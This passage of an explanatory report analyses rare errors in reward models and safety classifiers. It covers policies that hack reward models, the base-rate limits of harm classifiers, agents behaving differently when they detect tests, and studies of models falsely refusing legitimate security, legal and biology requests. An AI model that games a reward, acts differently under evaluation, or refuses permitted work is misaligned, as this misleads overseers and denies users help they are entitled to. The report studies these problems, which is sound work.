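where *f*⁻¹(*u*) is the true reward of a response that scores *u*. This is an average of true rewards in which the weight e^(*u*/β) grows exponentially with the score.

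With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0. The top tenth of responses by score makes up 63% of the policy's output, and the bottom half makes up less than 1%. The table applies the formula to four reward models. The starting model's expected true reward is 0.5.

| How the reward model ranks responses | Random pairs ranked correctly | Expected true reward, β = 0.1 | Expected true reward, β = 0.01 |
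|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 100% | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Bottom half backwards | 75% | 0.898 | 0.990 |
| Top half backwards | 75% | 0.595 | 0.510 |
| Worst 1% placed above all others | 98% | 0.815 | 0.368 |

The second and third reward models are equally accurate on pairs of the starting model's responses. But one produces a policy almost as good as a perfect reward model would, while the other misses most of the possible improvement.

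The case in the last row is the closest to a rare error. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss it, but their formula covers it. This reward model ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, and its only error is putting the worst 1% of responses at the top. With β = 0.1, those responses make up nearly 10% of the policy's output. With β = 0.01, they make up 63%, and the policy is worse than the model it started from. A developer who compared these reward models by accuracy on ordinary responses would pick this one over the one that ranks the bottom half backwards.

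The third assumption is the least realistic. Real reward models respond to features such as length, so two equally good responses can get very different scores. Because the theorem uses one *f* for all prompts, it also cannot describe a reward model that fails only on rare prompts. Its optimal policy treats each prompt separately, so a habit could not spread from one prompt to another as the goblins did. The theorem explains why a particular kind of error matters, but it does not predict how badly a given reward model will do.

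A reward model's errors on excellent responses are hard to correct because the starting model seldom writes such responses, even to common prompts, so there are few to learn from. Zhang and colleagues therefore used responses from stronger models to write better rubrics. Each rubric lists weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets. GPT-4.1 drafted a rubric for each prompt, compared two responses and added criteria that separated them. In one medical example, two strong responses were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

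The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on these rewards and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. On medical prompts, the model trained with the first-draft rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons. The win rate rose to 22.4% when GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics using a pair of good responses, 26.5% with a pair of great ones, and 34.4% with four pairs of great responses from varied models. The order was the same for finance and general prompts. In longer runs, models trained on the weaker rubrics improved and then declined quickly, while those trained on the best rubrics declined much later.

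GPT-4.1 also judged each comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose it so that the rubrics and the final judgments would reflect the same preferences. This allows a clean comparison between rubrics, but the win rates measure how well training captured GPT-4.1's preferences, which might differ from people's. The professional benchmarks provide a partial check, because experts wrote their criteria. On HealthBench, the score rose from 0.300 with the first-draft rubrics to 0.351 with the best ones.

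The results support the theorem only loosely. On pairs of high-quality responses, the rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. Agreement also rose on low-quality pairs, from 66.2% to 69.8%, so the experiment does not isolate accuracy on high-quality responses as the cause of the better policies. The rubrics with the highest agreement on high-quality pairs, 49.2%, also did not produce the best policy.

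### Rare errors of enormous size

In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, no score can exceed 1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when a reward model occasionally makes a huge error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the score *U* as the true value *V* plus an error *X*. What matters is how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

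e^(*tx*) × P(*X* > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0.

In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme values become rare much faster.

Their first theorem is that if a distribution is heavy-tailed, one can raise its average as high as one likes with as small a KL divergence as one likes. The trick is to make an extremely high value slightly more common. To add about 1 to the average score, a policy can produce responses that score at least *t* in a fraction 1/*t* of cases. The KL divergence is then roughly

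(1/*t*) × log[(1/*t*) / P(*X* > *t*)].

Suppose P(*X* > *t*) is 1/*t*³, which is heavy-tailed. The KL divergence needed for a given gain in the average is about 0.013 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for *t* = 1,000 and about 0.00003 nats for *t* = 1,000,000, so targeting rarer and larger errors achieves the same gain with less divergence. If P(*X* > *t*) is instead e^(−*t*), which is light-tailed, the divergence needed stays at about 1 nat however large *t* is. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, a limit on the KL divergence always limits the gain in the average.

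Another theorem extends the first to language models. If the reward model's errors make the starting model's scores heavy-tailed, while true value is light-tailed, some policies have enormous average scores despite being almost identical to the starting model and no more useful. Developers add a KL penalty to protect against reward errors, but it does almost nothing to rule out these policies.

These results show that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, and that true value might then grow too. They also prove that if the error *X* and the true value *V* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty enough makes the true value arbitrarily large. They acknowledge that real errors probably break the independence assumption, since a reward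 model may well make larger mistakes on bad responses than on good ones.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the reward model Starling 7B-alpha has heavy-tailed scores. Its scores on 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat looked approximately normal, which implies light tails. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens gave ambiguous evidence. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores and found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average score, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

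*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on in-distribution prompts. Its experiments had to distort the training rewards to study the heavy-tailed case. Neither paper rules out heavy tails in some thinly covered region, because a sample of ordinary responses contains few from such a region.

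Kwa and colleagues note that developers can prevent the catastrophe by using a reward that is bounded or light-tailed. A cap on the score is easy to add, and it stops a policy from gaining unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence. But it does not protect against ordinary reward hacking. Every score in the table above lies between 0 and 1, and a reward model that misplaced only 1% of responses still produced a policy worse than the starting model, although the policy had to move a noticeable distance (3.6 nats of KL divergence) to get there.

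### Does more data cure the problem?

Baldo and colleagues tried the natural response to a policy that exploits a reward model's errors, which is to collect examples of the exploits, label them as bad and retrain the reward model. They already had a list of exploits from Dynalize, their method for detecting reward hacking while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model then checks every new response for the listed habits and subtracts 0.5 points for each one it finds.

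In the counseling task, Dynalize found 20 habits, including stacked questions, long explanations of why a technique works, and unrequested reassurance. The researchers built about 15,000 new comparisons from that run's responses. In each comparison, the preferred response had a high score and none of the habits, while the other had at least one habit. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new reward model.

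A policy trained on the new reward model also hacked it. As before, the policy's performance on the counseling benchmark rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing. Accuracy on the reward model's own test set, 78.48% for the old model and 78.61% for the new one, did not predict this.

The new exploits overlap with the old ones more than Baldo and colleagues suggest when they describe them as mostly different. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same title, and both include restating the patient's words before asking a question. Other exploits are clearly different. Many of the original ones made replies longer, while the new list includes one-word sign-offs such as "Night." Retraining apparently left some old weaknesses in place and left room for new ones. The exact amount of overlap doesn't mean much, because this was one round of retraining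 on one task and a language model wrote both lists.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, report a more encouraging result. Instead of waiting for a policy to discover exploits, they used the reward model to search for its own mistakes. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Start with a language model trained to give good responses. As it writes, consider only the words it finds most likely, and among those favor the ones that lower the reward model's score. The result should be a good response with a bad score.
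2. Do the reverse with a language model trained to give bad responses, to get bad responses with good scores.
3. Keep a new response only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the response it is paired with.
4. Add the pair to the training data with the correct label and train a new reward model.

They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested these pairs influence training the most. This added about 10% to each of two datasets on helpfulness and harm.

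The search was better at finding good responses with bad scores than random changes or changes suggested by a large language model. It was only about as effective as those methods at finding bad responses with good scores. The new reward models were more robust on average to four alterations of the test responses: padding, repeated harmful phrases, misspelled harmful words and harmful words in capitals. However, they did slightly worse on capitals. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so drops of that size could be due to chance.

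The two experiments are compatible because they tested different things. Pathmanathan and Huang chose four alterations in advance and checked whether the reward model could withstand them. Baldo and colleagues let a policy search for any remaining weaknesses over 200 steps and about 100,000 responses. Pathmanathan and Huang did train policies on their improved reward model and got responses at least as harmless as before, but they stopped the reinforcement learning early. They do not call the reward model universally robust, and they warn that generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

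Targeted data can also reduce a known bias without removing it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models' choices differed from people's in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon.

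In the training data, human labelers only slightly preferred some of these features. When just one of two responses contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models relied on such features much more heavily than people did. One likely reason is that jargon and quality vary together in ordinary data, and few pairs differ in jargon alone. Bharadwaj and colleagues added such pairs, with the worse version marked as worse, and disagreement between the models and people fell by less than a fifth, to 32.5%, even though the researchers had already identified these biases and could produce them at will.

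The amount of data needed may also be large. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 responses from stronger models to the training data of an ordinary reward model, but this did not help the reward model guide the policy. They note that other teams have succeeded with up to 20 million high-quality examples, but specialist fields such as healthcare seldom have that many. Instead of adding examples, developers can change how the reward works, for instance by using separate reward models for different groups of people or by penalizing uncertain scores.

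Baldo and colleagues conclude that developers should keep looking for exploits during training. With Dynalize, the counseling policy finished at 3.80 on the benchmark instead of 3.37, and two other AI judges confirmed the advantage. But the method detects a habit only after it has started to spread. It accepts a new penalty only if the habit appears in responses to at least two of the 16 prompts it samples, with two responses to each. If a habit occurs independently in 1% of responses, each inspection has about a 4% chance of meeting that requirement; at 10%, the chance is about 84%.

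## What do safety classifiers miss in rare cases?

Companies that run chatbots also need to notice rare messages, because some of the most serious ones make up only about 0.01% of their traffic. People can't read every message, so the companies use safety classifiers to pick out some for review or special handling.

Three numbers describe how well a classifier does this. A "true case" here is a message of the kind the classifier looks for.

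- Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Doctors call it sensitivity.
- Precision is the share of flags that are true cases.
- The false-positive rate is the share of all other messages that the classifier flags by mistake.

### Why most flags for a rare harm are wrong

Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages shows signs of a mental health emergency, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million messages, there are 100 true cases, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 messages, or about 1,000. Its precision is therefore about 95/1,095, or under 9%.

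If π is the share of messages that are true cases, then

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

When a harm is rare, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. In the example, raising recall to 100% would lift precision to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would lift it to 49%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.99% of messages correctly, compared with 99.9% for this one.

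OpenAI compares its detection of unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false positives to get useful recall. Most classifiers score each message, and developers choose the threshold above which to flag it. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also flags more harmless messages, including some from novelists or nurses.

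Developers can also make the opposite choice. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (2018) describes a model for moving urgent X-rays up a radiologist's queue. A pneumothorax is air trapped around the lung, which can make it collapse. The model's false-positive rate was 3%, so if 1% of X-rays showed a pneumothorax, 12.5% of its flags would be correct. The developers considered this good enough for sorting a queue, since a radiologist would check about eight flagged X-rays for each true case, and more false alarms might lead radiologists to ignore the flags. But the same figures imply that the model caught only around 40% of pneumothoraces of all sizes, presumably in part because it wasn't designed to find small ones.

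Chatbot companies have many more flags to review. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of about 2.5 billion messages a day, the classifier in the example would raise 2.7 million flags daily, 2.5 million of them false. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A company in this position can hire more reviewers, let software act on unchecked flags, or raise the threshold and miss more cases.

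False positives also make rare harms hard to count. Counting every flag in the example as a true case would give a rate of 0.11% of messages, 11 times the real figure. Subtracting the expected false positives corrects this only if the developers know the false-positive rate very precisely. If they believed it was 0.105% when it was actually 0.1%, they would estimate that 0.005% of messages were true cases, half the real figure. This probably helps explain why OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its reported numbers a lot.

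### Why misses stay invisible

The classifier in the example misses only 5 true cases in a million messages, but at 2.5 billion messages a day, that comes to 12,500 missed cases daily. The company would have no direct way to know about them. Reviewers mostly read flagged messages, so they can measure precision by reading 1,000 flags and counting how many are right. To measure recall, they also need to know how many true cases the classifier missed.

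Reviewers can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged messages, but the sample has to be enormous. At 95% recall, about 1 in 200,000 unflagged messages is a true case, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would have a 95% chance of finding none. At 50% recall, that chance would still be 61%, so finding none is only weak evidence that the classifier has the higher recall.

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on messages that scored just below the threshold. This works less well for kinds of messages that were rare in the training data, where the classifier may give a message it should flag the same low score as small talk. User reports and a second classifier trained on different data can find some of these cases, but the second classifier helps little if its training data has the same gaps.

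A high overall recall can also hide a group of cases where the classifier catches nothing. Suppose 96 of 100 true cases are in English and the classifier catches 95 of them, while the other 4 are in Khmer and it catches none. The overall recall is 95%. If reviewers see only the messages the classifier flags, they never see the Khmer cases, and a new version retrained on their labels won't have any Khmer cases to learn from.

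OpenAI says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A classifier that reads one message at a time could miss these signs at any reasonable threshold, because no single message looks alarming.

### Hidden stratification

Developers can see a classifier's misses by testing it on cases that experts have already labelled. The test gives the overall recall on that set, but this average can still hide low recall on one group of cases if nobody has labelled the groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem and measured it in X-ray models.

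One model detected pneumothorax in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, which matched a well-known published result. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

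The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and about 80% had one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but 0.77 for those without, and its precision dropped from 90% to 60%. It had apparently learned to rely on the drain, a shortcut that works for most of the training examples and fails for the rest. Patients without a drain are also those who most need a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

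The model in the second example was much better, detecting hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and an overall recall of 98.1%. Recall was lower for cervical fractures, which break the neck of the thigh bone (91.1%), and for subtle fractures (90.0%). Cervical fractures were only 81 of the 643 fractures in the test set, but judging from the reported rates, they accounted for about 7 of the roughly 12 that the model missed.

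These gaps also depend on how easy a finding is to see and how accurately it was labeled, not just on how rare it is. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a model to tell normal X-rays of limbs from abnormal ones. Hardware such as surgical implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, yet the model's AUC for them was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall, because metal is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease was far more common, at 43%, but the AUC for it was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of such images as abnormal.

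*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) advises developers to test each relevant subset separately, which it says matters for US Food and Drug Administration approval. Developers can only do this for subsets they have labels for. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have. Nobody had recorded which patients had chest drains until a radiologist noticed the pattern. Other researchers have since built algorithms to search for unlabeled groups like this one.

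A safety classifier released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse has a similar gap. OpenAI (2026) published a model card for it, a document describing how a model works and performs. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black and 84.5–90.3% of those tagged as other racial groups. Abuse images tagged as Black were therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to go undetected.

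Rodriguez and colleagues do not identify a cause, and they call on OpenAI to investigate. The cause could be too few Black children in the training data, poor labels, or poor image quality. Rodriguez and colleagues also note that the gap matters in practice only if the test set resembles real images. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on past cases with the help of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit. Because those cases had all been detected, the test may be a poor measure of how the classifier handles kinds of abuse that usually escape detection. Outsiders can't tell whether other companies' classifiers are better or worse, because their developers don't publish model cards.

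The other published results leave it unclear how much the classifier misses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding roughly as many true cases. That nearly doubles precision, which helps the people who have to look at these images, but the comparison would not reveal cases that both classifiers miss. One early user, the company fal, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which also measures precision. Another, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall for one group.

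### OpenAI's sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer calculated that these percentages came to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of potential suicidal planning or intent.

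OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, some of whom wrote ideal responses while others rated the model's. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, then trained the model further and released the update on October 3. It had also begun to move sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This doesn't help when the system fails to detect that a conversation is sensitive, but the additional training could still help in those cases.

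A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with signs of psychosis or mania, far too few to compare two models. OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, each with more than 1,000 conversations, make such comparisons possible. The table shows the test results alongside OpenAI's estimates for real traffic. A response is "undesired" if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guides or, in the last row, if clinicians judged it undesirable.

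| | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Compliant responses on hard tests, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliant responses on hard tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Implied fall in undesired responses on hard tests | 89% | 61% | 94% |
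| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, so the 27% does not mean that the August model handled most conversations about psychosis badly. A model will score low on a test made largely of its own known failures, and a later model will tend to score higher even if it is only different, not better overall. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. On two other sets of difficult self-harm prompts in the addendum, the share of unsafe responses fell by 47% and 44%, compared with the 61% in the table.

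The estimates for real traffic are closer to what users experience, but they also have gaps. OpenAI published the reductions without the underlying rates, so a 65% fall could mean from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The company also had to find the relevant conversations before it could judge the responses, and it says such conversations are difficult to detect. If its detection missed people who expressed their distress indirectly, the 65% figure would not reflect how the model answered them.

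The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they do not depend on an automated grader. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. They used GPT-4o, an older model, as the comparison, so the last row of the table is not directly comparable with the others. They agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable only 71–77% of the time, compared with the 68% expected if two people each rejected a fifth of responses at random. Random disagreement also tends to make a real improvement look smaller, which may partly explain why the clinicians' figures are modest. Because the experts disagreed this often, the 92% is best read as the rate of compliance with OpenAI's guides, not as the share of responses that any given psychiatrist would approve.

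OpenAI's later publications contain newer test scores but no comparable update on how common these conversations are. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the October percentages still held, about 630,000 users would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.35 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the users, OpenAI's way of measuring, and the percentages themselves may well have changed since October.

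In the update, OpenAI also announced tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Its October 2026 system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes tests in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad responses. For a voice model released in July 2026, OpenAI converted written prompts into speech to cover situations too rare to sample from real use. The new model scored 0.84 on mental health, up from 0.57 for the previous voice mode, and 0.98 on self-harm, up from 0.72. OpenAI again chose areas where it expected its models to do worst.

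Results can differ between tests and real use even when the cases are comparable. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its score substantially, depending on whether the description was correct. The finding may not carry over to conversations about mental health, which the study did not cover, but it is a reason to doubt that correcting a hard test's score for the difficulty of its cases would be enough to give a real-world failure rate.

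## Why are unusual but legitimate requests refused?

Safety systems also mistakenly block people who mean no harm. A security analyst might ask how a piece of malware keeps running after a computer restarts, and someone writing malware might ask the same question in the same words. If a chatbot refuses to answer the analyst, this is called a false refusal, which means refusing or blocking a request that should have been answered.

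The usual explanation starts with the examples in safety training. The harmful ones include requests about malware, poisons and weapons, while the harmless ones are mostly about everyday subjects, because few people analyze malware or study toxins for a living. Suppose the training data contains 100 requests about malware, 95 from attackers and 5 from analysts. A model that refuses all of them gets 95% right. It could do better by finding some feature that marks out the analysts, but five examples give it little to learn from. Among real users the proportions may be reversed, and then the same rule is wrong 95% of the time. (That reversal would be a distribution shift on top of the thin coverage.)

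More examples of legitimate work would help if analysts' requests differ from attackers' in a way the model hasn't learned. If the wording is identical, more examples can only make the model refuse analysts and attackers alike less often.

Researchers measure false refusals with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest (2024) has 250 such requests written by hand, including a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and OR-Bench (2025) has 80,000 produced by automatic rewriting. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) notes that XSTest's creators identified overreaction to particular words as a primary cause of false refusals. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between a model's safety score and its rate of false refusals on OR-Bench. One would expect this correlation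 if all the models had similar trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones and differed mainly in how cautious they were.

### Refusals at a cyber defense competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied real requests rather than artificial benchmark questions. The 2,390 requests came from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an authorized event where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were made by defenders. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

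The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models most often refused requests about system hardening, or closing off a system's weak points (43.8%), followed by malware analysis (34.3%), vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%). They refused no requests about reading logs.

The refusal rate was 30.5% for requests containing a security term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues call such terms the dominant predictor of refusal. But the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, contained one of the terms, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests with none. The requests with security terms may also have asked for riskier things, so the vocabulary might not explain the whole difference.

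The models refused more often when told that the work was authorized, rejecting 21.8% of requests with a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) and 11.6% of those without one. They refused 50% of requests that had both a security term and a statement of authorization, though the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorization, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements themselves caused refusals, because the tasks stayed the same, but the difference is only about 11 refusals. The paper describes rephrasing the requests that the models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, some of the drop could be chance, since a model may answer on a second try what it refused on the first.

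The researchers suggest two reasons for the effect. A justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or the models may have learned that people trying to trick them often claim to be security researchers. If attackers claim authorization more often than honest users do, the claim is evidence of an attack, and it could be reasonable for the models to treat it that way. The competition data can't show whether attackers do this more often, because it contains no requests from them.

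To see what else the refusals had in common, Campbell and colleagues computed an embedding for each whole request, a list of numbers that is similar for similar requests. A classifier that used only these embeddings predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827, while one that used only the security terms and statements of authorization scored 0.572, little better than chance. Refused requests also tended to be similar to each other. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests most similar to a refused one, compared with 12.3% of the ten most similar to one they had not refused.

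The models evidently reacted to a request's overall content more than to a list of forbidden words. This fits the idea that they learned a refusal boundary that includes requests from both attackers and defenders. But refusals would also cluster if a developer had decided that its model should avoid certain topics.

The study has other limits. Its models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching responses for patterns such as statements of inability or advice to consult a professional, and counted vague answers as refusals too. They also warn that an autonomous agent can't rephrase a request the way a student can, but they tested only single exchanges.

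Campbell and colleagues did not examine any training data. They leave open what the boundary represents and mention closeness to harmful training examples as one possibility. Attributing the refusals to thin coverage of legitimate security work is therefore an inference from this study, not a finding. The multilingual experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues provides some support, since adding safety examples made a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. A direct test would add examples of legitimate security work to a model's training data, change nothing else, and count its refusals before and after.

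### Lawyers and people with unjust rules

Criminal lawyers also have to discuss violence and abuse, and confidentiality leads some of them to use small models that run on their own computers. Kucherenko and colleagues tested four such models in an October 2026 study. They took 1,000 harmless requests from five OR-Bench categories, including violence and illegal activity, and sent each one in four ways: alone, with an introduction from a defense lawyer, with an introduction from counsel to a national supreme court, and with a jailbreak that told the model to ignore its usual restrictions. Because every request appeared both with and without the claim of authority, this is a cleaner test than the competition data.

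Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B all refused significantly more often when the user claimed a legal role, with increases ranging from 2-fold to 20-fold. Gemma and Apertus refused these users more often than they refused the jailbreak. Qwen3 8B refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests when they had no introduction, and claiming a legal role made no significant difference.

The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. With the supreme-court introduction, Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French and from 1.4% to 3.9% in English. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the introduction, so Gemma's reaction to lawyers on the benchmark did not carry over to actual legal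 documents.

Kucherenko and colleagues think that models are already close to refusing harmless requests about crime, and that adding a claim of authority makes them refuse. They did not test that explanation, and their results cover only models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. But they did show that a lawyer who follows the standard advice to tell a chatbot about their role can get less help.

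Some legitimate requests do involve breaking a rule. Pattison and colleagues generated 1,290 cases with Gemini 3 Pro, most of them about rules that are unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to justified exceptions. In one, a journalist wants to get around an authoritarian government's censorship. The researchers tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade such rules. The pattern persisted when answering required no dangerous knowledge.

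In 57.5% of cases the models discussed what was wrong with the rule, yet they commonly declined to help anyway. Pattison and colleagues call this "blind refusal". When a model describes the problem in its refusal, ignorance of the problem can't be the reason it refused. However, GPT-5.4 classified the responses, and the tested models were given only the user's account. People can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should help someone break a rule based on that person's account alone, so these refusals are harder to call false than the ones at the cyber defense competition.

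### Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic began to rely more on separate classifiers that can block a request even if the main model would have answered it. In April it released Claude Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work. Anthropic presented the release as a trial for more capable future models.

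Complaints followed quickly. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarizes reporting by The Register, counts more than 30 in April about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users said the safeguards had flagged ordinary software development, work on the structure of biological molecules, and teaching material on cybersecurity. These complaints don't show how often legitimate requests are flagged, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many similar requests went through without trouble.

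In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, forum user pell described asking Opus 4.7 in May 2026 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The chat stopped with a notice that the model's safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and an option to continue with an older model, Sonnet 4. In a new session, a question about the virus itself went through, but a question about developing a vaccine triggered the filter again. A second user got the same result with a question about the Andes virus, a type of hantavirus.

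The classifier may have been trained on few harmless questions about hantavirus vaccines. Or Anthropic may have deliberately chosen to block questions about vaccine development, since it involves handling a pathogen. The users' reports fit both explanations equally well.

Anthropic said openly that most of the blocking in its next major release, Claude Fable 5, was deliberate. The model launched on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. The next day, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). According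 to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average can hide a much higher rate in a single profession. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the classifiers diverted all of them, the overall rate could still be only 3%, but a biologist would almost never get an answer from Fable 5. The figure also combines correct and mistaken flags. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The company also apologized for hiding another set of safeguards, on AI development, and made them visible.

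In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026), Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten its rules for what to block, describing harmless uses in detail, and had asked internal and external experts for comments. It then built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to another model. Fable 5 can now explain lab results, teach biology and help with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

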